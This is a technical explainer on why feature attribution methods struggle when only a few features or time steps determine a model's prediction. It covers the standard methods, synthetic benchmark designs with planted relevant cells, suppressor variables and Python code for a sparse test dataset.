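# Why feature attribution methods struggle when only a few features or time steps matter

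## What attribution methods compute, and why a small relevant set is a hard case

Feature attribution methods score each input of a machine learning model by how much it mattered to one prediction. People apply them to models, mostly neural networks, whose inner workings are too complex to interpret directly. The methods developed in image classification, where a user can overlay the scores on a picture of a dog, for example, and see whether the high scores fall on the dog or on the grass behind it.

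Other data offer no such check. Suppose a series records 50 features over 50 time steps, giving 2,500 input cells, each of which holds one feature at one time step. The designer of the data fills every cell with random noise of standard deviation 1, then picks 100 cells, 4% of the total, and adds 1 to each of them in one class and subtracts 1 in the other. Only those 100 cells determine the class. A network trained on many such series classifies new ones almost perfectly. Can an attribution method applied to that network identify the 100 cells? *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) tested many methods this way on series of the same size, and in its sparsest cases fewer than 5% of the cells carried information.

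The 100 cells form the relevant set, the inputs that the designer chose to determine the label. She generated the other 2,400, the decoys, independently of the label. The 100 relevant cells can be two features that carry the signal at all 50 steps, which is a rare-feature case, or all 50 features at only two steps, which is a rare-time case.

In practical problems, often only a few features or time steps matter. A hospital alarm may depend on a short rise in one patient's blood pressure. In anomaly detection, the signal can be even sparser. Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, included a dataset of 50 steps and three channels in which a change to a single point can change the prediction. They set each series to zero, restored its points in order of their scores, and counted how often the model's original prediction returned. With 1% of the data restored, all twelve methods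 they compared had reached 90% agreement. If most series are normal and the model also labels an all-zero series normal, much of that agreement would occur without restoring any points. But to reach 95% agreement, the best method needed 2% of the data and the worst needed 90%.

In another example, from genomics, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (*Not Just A Black Box*, 2016) trained a network to detect whether two short DNA patterns, GATA and CAGATG, occur together in a sequence of 200 bases, so only ten of the bases matter. In the sequence they display, a common method called gradient times input missed GATA altogether. This is only an illustration, since it is one sequence from a paper that introduces a competing method. Security researchers face the same difficulty when they look for a hidden trigger, a small pattern that an attacker has planted in the training data so that the model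 misbehaves whenever the pattern appears.

### The standard methods

Here x is the input, xᵢ is cell i, and S(x) is the model's output score for the class of interest. An attribution map is the set of scores a method gives for one prediction, with one score for each cell. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the map has the same shape as the input, so for the series above it is a 50 by 50 grid of numbers.

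The simplest score is the gradient:

∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures how fast the output would change if the value in cell i changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed such a map for an image classifier with a single backward pass through the network, so the method takes little compute. A well-known weakness is that the gradient can be zero for an input that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x alone raised the output. The same can happen when a network is very confident in its answer.

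Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the value in the cell:

xᵢ · ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

This score estimates how much the output would fall if the cell were set to zero, assuming the slope stays constant between the cell's current value and zero. The score is still zero where the slope at x is zero.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan propose, replaces the slope at one point by an average of slopes. The user picks a reference input x′, an uninformative input that is often all zeros, and moves in a straight line from x′ to x:

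(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A cell's score is the change in its value from x′ to x times its average gradient along the path. In the one-variable example, with x′ = 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. The input changes by 2, so the score is 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. Computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network in practice.

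SmoothGrad averages too, but over a small neighbourhood of x. It adds random noise ε to the input n times and takes the mean of the resulting gradients:

(1/n) · Σ ∂S(x + ε)/∂xᵢ

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) proposes that gradients fluctuate at a scale too small to be meaningful. When the researchers moved in small steps from one image to another that looked identical to a human, the gradient for a single pixel swung sharply, even though the network was right at every step. Averaging the maps from noisy copies of an image gave cleaner maps, with little further change beyond about 50 copies. The researchers judged this by eye because they had no ground truth, and they left open whether the noise in the raw maps reflects something real about how the network classifies. The noise is now common knowledge, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) mentions it as the reason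 to move on to coarser maps.

Feature ablation needs no gradients at all. It replaces a cell with its reference value and records the drop in the output:

S(x) − S(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ)

Occlusion does the same with a block of neighbouring inputs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square over an image and monitoring the classifier's output. In the opening case, ablating each cell separately takes 2,500 runs of the model, plus one for the intact series. Ablation can also miss inputs that make each other redundant. Ancona and colleagues observe that in an image with many white pixels in one area, deleting one of them may hardly change the score, while deleting several together lowers it.

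Permutation works like ablation, except that the replacement value comes from another series in the same batch:

S(x) − S(x with xᵢ taken from another series)

The score is the change in output when the cell holds a realistic but unrelated value, so the user needs no reference input.

Shapley value sampling comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides the proceeds of a game among its players. Here the cells are the players. The procedure puts them in a random order, starts from the reference input, and switches the cells to their real values one after another:

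average over random orders of [S(cells up to and including i) − S(cells before i)]

Cells that have not yet been added keep their reference values. The score for cell i is the average change in output when cell i is added. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes a variant that fills the absent cells from a randomly chosen real example. An exact Shapley value averages over every possible order, which is infeasible for 2,500 cells, so in practice people average over a sample of orders. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, note that one order gives a contribution for every input and takes one model run per input plus one, here 2,501 runs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many.

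### A function small enough to check by hand

The function f(a, b, c) = 3a + b does not depend on its third input, c. It is a white-box function, meaning one written by hand to stand in for a trained model, so we know which inputs it uses. The relevant set is a and b, and c is the decoy. The reference input is all zeros. When a = 1, b = 4 and c = 5, the output is 7.

| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
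| Gradient | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Feature ablation | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley value sampling | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The gradient is the list of coefficients, 3, 1 and 0. Multiplying it by the inputs gives 3, 4 and 0. Integrated Gradients gives the same result, because it averages the slopes of f along a path and those slopes are the same everywhere. Setting a to zero lowers the output from 7 to 4, a drop of 3, and setting b to zero lowers it to 3, a drop of 4. In the Shapley procedure, a adds 3 and b adds 4 in any order, so one random order gives the exact answer. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and ablation always agree on a linear model.

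The gradient ranks *a* first, and every other method ranks *b* first. Neither ranking is wrong. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution, which describes how a small change in a feature would affect the output. They call the others global attributions, which divide the model's actual output among the features.

Attribution scores depend on the reference input as much as on the method. If the reference value of b changes from 0 to 4, Integrated Gradients, ablation and Shapley sampling all give b a score of 0, because b no longer differs from its reference. Something similar can happen by chance in the opening case, where a relevant cell holds a signal of +1 or −1 plus noise. Sometimes the noise cancels the signal and leaves a value near zero. With an all-zero reference, these three methods and gradient times input then give the cell a score close to zero, however heavily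 the network weights it.

For nonlinear functions, the methods give different answers even when the function is known exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with zeros as the reference. Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the whole output, since x₁ is the smaller number all along the path from the reference to the input. Shapley values give each input one half. Ablation gives each input 1, because setting either to zero makes the output 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the first two answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

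### From a formula to a trained network

Every method in the table gave the decoy exactly zero. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values guarantee this, because by definition they give no credit to an input that never affects the output. So if either method gives credit to decoys in a real network, we have to look for the cause in what the network does with the series, not in the method's definition. Most tests on time series use one of three kinds of network.

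An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the series one time step at a time and carries a memory forward. At each step, multiplying units called gates control how much of the old memory it keeps and how much of the new step it adds. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that a fully open or fully shut gate has a gradient near zero, even when its setting determines the output.

A temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides small filters along the time axis, each covering a few steps. Higher layers combine the outputs of lower ones over wider spans, so the top layer can cover a long stretch of the series.

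A transformer compares every time step with every other and computes a weight for each pair. It then represents each step as a weighted mixture of all the steps, and repeats this over several layers. Since the comparison ignores order, the network also receives a code for each step's position.

All three start training with random weights, and ordinary training doesn't force a decoy's influence to exactly zero. Suppose training had produced f = 3a + b + 0.1c. With c = 5, every global method in the table would give c a score of 0.5. That score is correct because the model does use c slightly, even though doing so doesn't help. In the opening case, this could happen 2,400 times.

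### Precision, recall and the base rate

Evaluators score a map by accepting the top-ranked cells as the method's answer and comparing them with the ground-truth mask, which is 1 for every cell in the relevant set and 0 elsewhere. Precision is the share of accepted cells that are relevant. Recall is the share of the relevant set that is accepted. The opening case has 100 relevant cells. If 60 of them are in the top 100, accepting those 100 cells gives 60% precision and 60% recall. If 90 are in the top 500, accepting all 500 raises recall to 90% but lowers precision to 18%.

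The base rate is the share of all inputs that belong to the relevant set, here 4%. It is also the precision that a random ranking achieves on average at any cut-off. A small relevant set lowers precision even when a method's error rate stays the same. Suppose a method ranks all 100 relevant cells high but also ranks 5% of the 2,400 decoys among them. That adds 120 decoys, so precision is 100 out of 220, or 45%. If 1,000 of the 2,500 cells were relevant, the same 5% would add only 75 decoys, and precision would be 93%. The method separates relevant cells from decoys equally well in both cases, but the sparse case has more decoys to misrank and fewer relevant cells to outweigh them. Relative to chance, the sparse result even looks better, at eleven times the base rate compared with a little over two.

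Still, sparse tests are demanding for a good reason. If a map highlights 220 cells and most of them are meaningless, it doesn't help a doctor to know that random selection would have done worse. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) makes the same criticism of long maps in general. This problem is one motive for mask-based explainers, which search for the smallest set of inputs that preserves the model's output.

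### What a low score is supposed to prove

Tests with planted answers rest on an inference with three premises:

1. The designer knows the relevant set.
2. The trained model uses that set to reach its output.
3. The metric measures how well a map recovers the set.

If all three premises hold, a low score means the attribution method is at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated errors by the attribution method from errors by the model or artefacts of altering the data, so they turned to axioms instead. Planting the answer helps separate these causes, but each of the three premises can fail.

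The first failed in a small way in the DNA experiment. Shrikumar and colleagues surrounded the planted patterns with random bases, which occasionally formed one of the patterns by chance. Most of the network's mistakes came from such sequences. A map that highlighted the accidental copy would have been wrong according to the designer's key, even though it correctly showed what the network had used.

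The second premise may be false even when accuracy is high. In the opening case, each relevant cell carries the same signal with independent noise, so a network that averaged just nine of them would classify about 99.9% of series correctly. A perfect map of that network would highlight only those nine cells, and its recall would be 9%. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model need not use all the informative features it receives.

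The min(x₁, x₂) example also applies to the third premise. A ground-truth mask marks both inputs because the function depends on both. Integrated Gradients assigns x₂ zero attribution, which halves its recall, even though it has computed exactly what its definition requires. The following sections test the premises in turn, starting with how the data is constructed.

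## Building test data in which only a few inputs matter

To know for certain which inputs matter, a designer has to generate the data herself. She decides how many inputs carry the signal, where they are, whether they move between examples, how strong the signal is, whether the inputs act alone or together, and what noise surrounds them. Besides changing how hard the test is, some of these decisions can invalidate the second premise, that the model uses the planted inputs.

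### How many cells, and where they lie

Ismail and colleagues' box datasets systematically vary most of these choices. As in the opening case, the researchers fill a 50 by 50 grid with noise, then add 1 to each marked cell in the positive class and subtract 1 in the negative class. The marked cells usually form a rectangle. They cover more than 35% of the grid (875 cells) in a normal box, less than 10% (250 cells) in a small box, and less than 5% (125 cells) in the Rare Feature and Rare Time layouts, which imitate anomalies.

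In Rare Feature, a small group of features is relevant at most time steps, while in Rare Time, most features are relevant but only within a short window. Even at the same base rate, the two layouts test for different mistakes. The table below gives the precision of two crude maps for three ways of placing 100 relevant cells in the grid. One map highlights every feature at a single relevant time step, and the other highlights a single relevant feature at every time step.

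| Layout of the 100 cells | All features at one relevant step | All steps of one relevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Rare feature: 2 features × 50 steps | 4% | 100% |
| Rare time: 50 features × 2 steps | 100% | 4% |
| Small box: 10 features × 10 steps | 20% | 20% |

A method that finds the right moment but cannot distinguish between features gets perfect precision in the rare-time case and does no better than chance in the rare-feature case. Ismail and colleagues found that this mistake is common, but a benchmark with only rare-time data would not detect it. The small box detects errors about both time and features, though it penalises each of them less.

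In *Supplementary Material*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) show results for ten layouts. Four are boxes (normal or small, fixed or moving), four are rare layouts (feature or time, fixed or moving), and two are positional. Each layout is paired with seven kinds of noise in turn, which makes 70 datasets. Their code is public in *TS Interpretability Benchmark*.

### Signals that move

In the fixed layouts, the relevant cells are the same in every series, so a network can learn their positions once. In the moving layouts, their positions change from series to series. This is closer to practice, where a patient's blood pressure may rise at any hour, and it means an attribution method can't be right just by producing the same map every time.

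Moving the signal also lets a network classify inputs without locating it. Suppose the 100 relevant cells move freely and the noise is independent with standard deviation 1. A network could add up all 2,500 cells. The signal contributes +100 or −100 to the sum, and the noise has a standard deviation of √2,500 = 50, so the sign of the sum gives the right class 97.7% of the time. Ismail and colleagues report results for models with accuracy above 95%, a threshold this network could pass. Because it weights every cell equally, a correct map of its gradients would be flat, and the evaluator would wrongly blame the attribution method.

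In the positional layouts, the signal has the same value in both classes, and only its position determines the label. In the temporal version, the signal appears in a fixed time window for each class, but the features that carry it vary from series to series. In the feature version, each class has a fixed group of features that carry the signal, but the time at which it appears varies.

In such data, the absence of a signal can also be evidence. Suppose class A has its signal at steps 10 to 14 and class B has its signal at steps 35 to 39. A network could use only steps 10 to 14 and predict B whenever they contain no signal. For a class B series, a correct attribution map of that network would highlight steps 10 to 14, where the ground-truth mask contains only zeros.

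### How strong the signal is

The constant the designer adds, usually written μ, determines how many of the relevant cells a network needs. If the noise is independent with standard deviation 1 and a network averages k relevant cells, its accuracy is Φ(μ√k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Ismail and colleagues use μ = 1 by default. The table compares μ = 1 with a weaker signal, again for 100 relevant cells.

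| Relevant cells the network uses | Accuracy at μ = 1 | Accuracy at μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99.9% | 81.6% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 93.3% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 98.3% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.9% |

With μ = 1, nine cells are enough, as in the opening case. With μ = 0.3, a network that ignores half of the relevant cells makes more than ten times as many errors as one that uses them all. The weaker signal also reduces the accuracy of the shortcut of adding up every cell from 97.7% to 72.6%. A designer who wants the mask to match what the network uses should therefore choose a signal just strong enough to make the task solvable.

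Ismail and colleagues instead address the same problem with small boxes, which keep μ at 1 but contain fewer informative cells and therefore less redundancy.

### Inputs that act singly or jointly

In the fixed box datasets, every relevant cell is informative by itself. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, built data in which the relevant inputs are informative in combination. Each dataset has 1,000 samples, half of them positive, and each sample is a row of numbers with no time dimension. In the four main datasets, every feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the label depends on two to six of them, while the rest are decoys. The researchers raised the total number of features in steps to 2,048, where two relevant features give a base rate of about 0.1%.

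In the RING dataset, a sample is positive if its first two features place it on a ring around the centre of the unit square:

|√((x₀ − 0.5)² + (x₁ − 0.5)²) − 0.35| ≤ 0.1151

In the XOR dataset, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", a sample is positive if exactly one of the two features is above 0.5:

(x₀ − 0.5)(0.5 − x₁) ≥ 0

No straight line separates the classes in either dataset, but a single RING feature still gives some information about the label. The outer edge of the ring lies 0.465 from the centre, so a sample with x₀ = 0.02 is negative whatever x₁ is. At x₀ = 0.2 the chance of a positive label is 71%, and at x₀ = 0.5 it is 46%. The pattern is symmetric around 0.5, so each feature has zero linear correlation with the label, but a method that can detect nonlinear relationships can find each feature on its own. Passemiers and colleagues confirmed this by using mutual information,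 a measure of how much knowing one variable tells you about another, to identify both features at every size.

A single XOR feature does not, on its own, help predict whether a sample is positive. At x₀ = 0.2 the sample is positive when x₁ is above 0.5, and at x₀ = 0.9 it is positive when x₁ is below 0.5. Each of these conditions holds with probability one half, and at every other value of x₀ the sample is also equally likely to be positive or negative. Passemiers and colleagues explain that a decision tree gains nothing by splitting the data on one XOR feature, because both parts still contain equal shares of positives and negatives.

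In a finite sample, decoys can appear more predictive than the real features. With 1,000 samples, the correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Among 2,046 decoys, the largest correlation is typically about 0.11. Because the model is trained only on this sample, it can learn to rely on such a decoy.

This is an obstacle to learning more than to attribution. Once a network has learned the XOR rule, moving either feature across 0.5 flips the answer, so both features matter to its predictions. A low score on XOR data could mean that the attribution method failed or that the network never learned the rule. Passemiers and colleagues keep the main experiments at 1,000 samples while they add decoys, so the base rate falls as learning gets harder, and readers cannot separate the two effects using the scores alone.

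Two larger datasets combine these rules. In RING+XOR, a sample is positive if features 0 and 1 satisfy a narrower ring condition or features 2 and 3 satisfy a stricter XOR condition:

|√((x₀ − 0.5)² + (x₁ − 0.5)²) − 0.35| ≤ 0.0704, or (x₂ − 0.5)(0.5 − x₃) ≥ 0.0337

RING+XOR+SUM tightens both conditions further. It also labels an input positive if the sum of features 4 and 5, plus some noise, is high.

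The combined rules have two side effects. First, the stricter XOR condition makes its features individually informative. If x₂ = 1, the condition holds for 43% of the values of x₃, but if x₂ = 0.6, it holds for only 16%. So only the separate XOR dataset tests a pure interaction. Second, the set of relevant features now differs between samples. In RING+XOR, about four-fifths of the positive samples satisfy just one of the two conditions, so the other pair of features did not produce their label. Passemiers and colleagues average the attribution scores over many samples to get one ranking, so a mask with all four features is reasonable for their purpose, but it would be the wrong ground truth for a single sample's attribution map.

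The set of relevant features is debatable in a fifth dataset, DAG. Passemiers and colleagues generate it from a network of cause-and-effect relations, in which some features cause the label and others only share a cause with it. Seven features are relevant if only causes count, and 81 if correlated features count too. Training a model to predict the label does not favor the seven causes over the other correlated features.

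### Writing the function by hand

All of these designs leave open what the trained network uses. Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid this problem in one experiment by using a white-box function. Its input is a grid of 50 features and 50 steps, and at each time step t it returns one number:

f(X)ₜ = the sum of xₜ,ᵢ² over the relevant features i, if t is a relevant step, and 0 otherwise

In the rare-feature version, five randomly chosen features are relevant from step 13 to step 38. In the rare-time version, features 13 to 38 are relevant at five consecutive steps, chosen at random. The reported count is 25 × 5 = 125 relevant cells, or 5% of the grid. (If both endpoints are included, the range 13 to 38 has 26 members and the share is 5.2%.) Each feature follows a mildly autocorrelated process, in which each value depends a little on the previous three.

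There is no training, so a decoy has exactly zero influence on the output. If a method assigns importance to decoys, the network cannot be the cause. However, the mask marks every relevant cell as 1, even though their contributions differ. Each relevant cell contributes its squared value, and for normally distributed values, about a quarter of these cells contribute less than a tenth of the average. A method that correctly gives them small scores loses recall at any cut-off that excludes those scores.

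Crabbé and van der Schaar's second experiment, the state task, again uses a trained network. Each series has three features and 200 steps. A hidden state switches between two values, and the network predicts a yes-or-no label at every step. The probability of "yes" depends on feature 2 in the first state and on feature 3 in the second, in both cases through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Feature 1 never affects the label. They generate 1,000 series, 800 for training and 200 for testing.

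Exactly one of the three cells is relevant at each step, so the base rate is one third. This makes the state task a poor test of sparsity, but it does test whether an attribution map identifies the relevant feature as that feature changes over time.

The mask also leaves out inputs that a good network would use. The network isn't given the state and has to infer it from the features. Feature 2 averages 1.6 in the first state and −0.4 in the second, and feature 3 averages 0.5 and −1.5, all with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Both features therefore help identify which of them matters. In the second state, the mask marks only feature 3, but a well-trained network also uses feature 2 to infer the state.

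The published switching matrix also has two identical rows, each with a 10% chance of the first state and a 90% chance of the second. If these values are correct, the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and a map that always highlighted feature 3 would be right about nine times in ten. The matrix may be a misprint, so anyone rerunning the task should check it first.

### What surrounds the signal

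Ismail and colleagues generate each of their layouts with seven kinds of background. In the formulas, εₜ is normal noise with standard deviation 1.

| Background | Value at time t |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | εₜ |
| Harmonic | sin(2π · 2t) + εₜ |
| Pseudo-periodic | Aₜ sin(2πfₜt) + εₜ, with random amplitude Aₜ and a frequency fₜ that varies around 2 |
| Autoregressive | 0.9Xₜ₋₁ + εₜ |
| Continuous autoregressive | 0.9Xₜ₋₁ + 0.001ε + εₜ |
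| Nonlinear autoregressive moving average | 0.3Xₜ₋₁ + 0.05Xₜ₋₁ · (sum of ten recent values) + 1.5Uₜ₋₉Uₜ + 0.1 + εₜ, with U uniform between 0 and 0.5 |
| Gaussian process mixture | smooth random curves with a chosen covariance |

With the printed parameters, the continuous autoregressive process is almost the same as the ordinary one because the extra term is a thousandth the size of the noise.

The background can change the difficulty of a test even when the signal stays the same. Autoregressive noise drifts slowly, so neighbouring steps share most of it and averaging over time removes little. In the rare-feature case with two features, 50 steps and μ = 1, the best possible classifier reaches only about 88% accuracy in autoregressive noise, compared with practically 100% in Gaussian noise. In the rare-time case, the best classifier still gets almost everything right in autoregressive noise,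 because the noise is independent across the 50 features. On autocorrelated data, rare-feature scores therefore come from a harder classification task than rare-time scores, which affects any comparison between them.

Autocorrelation also makes it less clear which cells near the edge of a box are relevant. The cell just before a box carries no signal, but its noise is correlated with the noise in the first cell inside. A good model can use the outside cell to estimate that noise and subtract it, which makes the outside cell a suppressor variable.

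Researchers have mostly written this kind of generator from scratch for each study. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, offers a Python package that standardises the work. Each series is the sum of two parts:

x = n + f

The background n can be Gaussian noise, uniform noise, red noise, a random walk, a seasonal pattern or a trend. The feature f is a pattern that identifies the class, such as a peak, a trough or a smooth pulse, and is zero outside a chosen time window. The package records the window as the ground-truth mask. In series with several channels, each channel can have its own background and feature, and the user can align the windows across channels.

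Baer's example has one channel and 100 steps of Gaussian noise. One class contains a smooth pulse and the other an oscillation with a period of ten steps, both with amplitude 3 and at a random position. The window containing the pattern covers 30% of the series, so the example is not sparse. Shortening the window to 5% and placing it in one of ten channels would make the test sparse, with five relevant cells in 1,000, or 0.5%. The mask marks the entire window, although a network might recognise the pulse from its highest few points.

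Baer warns that generators can introduce unintended differences between the classes, which a model may then use in place of the planted feature. Normalisation can easily introduce such a difference. Suppose the designer adds 3 to the values at 30 of 100 steps in one class and subtracts 3 at 30 steps in the other, then rescales every series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The signal moves the mean of each series by 0.9, so rescaling shifts all 70 background cells in the opposite direction by 0.9 of their own standard deviation. A network could then classify the series from the background cells alone. In a rare-feature design where the signal covers all 50 steps, rescaling each feature within each series would remove the signal, because subtracting the mean also subtracts the added constant. It is safer to compute one mean and one standard deviation from the whole training set and apply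 them to every cell.

Scenery causes the same problem in image tests. In ordinary photographs, some birds appear mostly among trees, so a network may classify the bird by the trees. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) uses images of circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, drawn on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. These six kinds of shape are the classes. The colour, rotation, size and position of each shape are random, and some shapes are very small to challenge methods that produce coarse, blurry maps. All six classes use the same set of backgrounds, and the test images have different backgrounds from the training images.

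The networks in Domeniconi and colleagues' experiments classify about 99% of the test images correctly. Since the background carries no information about the class, the networks must be using the shape. The accuracy doesn't show which part of the shape they use. A corner, for example, may be enough to rule out a circle. The pixels inside the outline also matter when a shape is empty, because they distinguish an empty circle from a filled one, so a mask that covered only the drawn line would leave out pixels the network needs. The paper doesn't report the sizes of the shapes, so readers can't work out the base rate or how the scores change with it.

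### Choosing among the designs

No single design covers every possible failure, and several of them confuse an error by the method with an error by the model.

| Design | Relevant share | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare Feature | under 5% | whether a map separates features at the same step | whether it finds a brief event |
| Rare Time | under 5% | whether a map finds the right moment | whether it separates features |
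| Small fixed box | under 10% | errors in time and errors among features | whether a map adapts to each series |
| Moving layouts | varies | whether a map adapts to each series | whether the network located the signal at all |
| Positional layouts | not reported | whether a map works when only position differs | which class's position the network checked |
| RING | 2 of up to 2,048 features | whether a method finds nonlinear signals | whether it finds a pure interaction |
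| XOR | 2 of up to 2,048 features | whether a method finds a pure interaction | whether the method or the training failed |
| White-box regressor | about 5% | errors by the attribution method alone | problems that arise in trained networks |
| State task | one third | whether a map follows a changing relevant feature | performance when relevant inputs are rare |
| xaitimesynth | chosen by the user | whether a map finds a pattern in time | which points of the pattern the network needs |
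| Shapes on cluttered pages | not reported | whether a map is fine enough for small objects | the effect of a particular base rate |

A sensible order is to start with the white-box function, where any credit to a decoy comes from the attribution method, and then test a network trained on rare-feature and rare-time datasets. Signals that move and features that interact can be added later, once the simpler tests have shown that the network learns the planted rule.

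### A complete specification

The following dataset is the rare-feature version of the opening case, with independent Gaussian noise, equally large classes and a weaker signal, μ = 0.3 in place of 1. This Python code generates it:

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
mask = np.zeros((50, 50))      # rows: time steps, columns: features
mask[:, [11, 36]] = 1          # rare feature
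# mask[[24, 25], :] = 1        # rare time: use this line instead

def make(n):
    y = rng.permutation(np.repeat([-1, 1], n // 2))
    noise = rng.standard_normal((n, 50, 50))
    return noise + 0.3 * y[:, None, None] * mask, y

x_train, y_train = make(10_000)
x_test, y_test = make(2_000)
```

The best possible accuracy is 99.9%, but a network that used only one of the two features could reach at most 98.3%. A test accuracy clearly above 98.3% is therefore evidence that the network uses both. With 2,000 test series, sampling error is small enough to tell the two figures apart. The training set is also large enough, because a very simple classifier, which weights each cell by the difference between its averages in the two classes, should reach about 99.8%.

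The designer can make the relevant set smaller without changing the best possible accuracy by keeping μ√k equal to 3, where k is the number of relevant cells. For example, one feature at 25 steps would need μ = 0.6 and have a base rate of 1%. The base rate is 4% in both the rare-feature and rare-time versions of the dataset in the code, as in the opening case.

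## Checking that the model relies on the planted inputs

A network that classifies nearly all the test series in this dataset must use the planted cells, because nothing else in the data carries information about the label. A correct attribution map of that network can still differ from the ground-truth mask, because an input can "matter" in at least four senses:

1. The input is statistically related to the label.
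2. The model's output depends on the input, so changing that input alone can change the output.
3. The model cannot keep its prediction without the input.
4. In this one example, the input's value pushes the output towards the predicted class.

The mask follows the first sense. Gradients measure the second, ablation tests something close to the third, and the sign of an Integrated Gradients or Shapley score reflects the fourth. The answers differ for each of these inputs:

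| Input | Related to the label | Output depends on it | Prediction fails without it | Pushes towards the class here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten copies that a model averages | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A copy that the model ignores | yes | no | no | no |
| A record of noise that the model subtracts from another input | no | yes | sometimes | sometimes |
| A planted cell in which noise has reversed the signal | yes | yes | no | no |

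### Ten copies of one input

Suppose ten inputs always hold the same value, 1 in the positive class and 0 in the negative class. One model averages them, another takes their maximum, and a third uses only the first input. All three return the same output on every example that can occur, so no accuracy test can tell them apart. For a positive example, with zeros as the reference, the methods give these scores:

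| Method | Average | Maximum | First input only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.1 each | 1 for one copy and 0 for the rest, or 0.1 each | 1 for the first, 0 for the rest |
| Feature ablation | 0.1 each | 0 each | 1 for the first, 0 for the rest |
| Shapley values | 0.1 each | 0.1 each | 1 for the first, 0 for the rest |

When the model takes the maximum, ablating one copy leaves nine others at 1, so the output doesn't change. In the Shapley procedure, whichever copy comes first in the random order raises the output from 0 to 1, and the later ones add nothing. Each copy comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each gets a value of 0.1. The gradient has no unique value when inputs tie, and software either picks one copy or splits the slope among them. If one copy were 1.01 and the others 1, the gradient would be 1 for that copy and 0 for the rest, while the Shapley values would hardly change,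 at 0.11 for that copy and 0.1 for each of the others.

The mask marks all ten copies. In the second model, ablation correctly shows that no single copy is needed, but it therefore ranks the copies level with decoys. A mask-based explainer could keep one copy and discard nine, as its designers intended, and have a recall of only 10%. Many real image networks also take maximums, using max-pooling layers that keep only the largest of several neighbouring values.

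### Inputs that only cancel noise

Now suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the model receives two inputs:

x₁ = y + d, x₂ = d

Here d is random noise, independent of the label, so x₂ by itself carries no information about the label. But f = x₁ − x₂ equals y exactly, so a model with both inputs is always right. If d has a standard deviation of 1, the best model with x₁ alone is right 84% of the time. x₂ is therefore a suppressor variable.

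*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which age is a suppressor. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading.

A positive example with d = −2 has x₁ = −1, x₂ = −2 and f = 1. With zeros as the reference, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, ablation and Shapley values all give −1 to x₁, the only input related to the label, and +2 to x₂, which is unrelated to the label.

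Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the general case. Both inputs contain noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and only x₁ contains the signal. The weights of the best classifier have the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

In one setting they plot, c is 0.8, s₁² is 0.8 and s₂² is 0.5. The ratio is then −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative input's. Adding the suppressor raises accuracy from 87% with x₁ alone to 97%.

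The paper derives the suppressor's score under many methods. The score is nonzero for the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SHAP (a widely used approximation of Shapley values) and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs near one example. Permutation importance, which the researchers define as the increase in squared error after shuffling an input, gives the suppressor about a quarter of x₁'s score in the setting above. Their formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared inputs, which doesn't follow from the method's definition. For a linear model, the score should be the input's weight times its distance from the reference. This is also nonzero, so their conclusion still holds.

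A few methods gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero. The simplest, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. Another, FIRM, measures how much the average output varies with the input's value. These methods gave the suppressor zero because they use the correlations in the training data as well as the model. For the same reason, they can give high scores to inputs the model doesn't use. In the model that uses only the first of ten copies, Pattern gives all ten the same score, although the other nine have no influence on the output.

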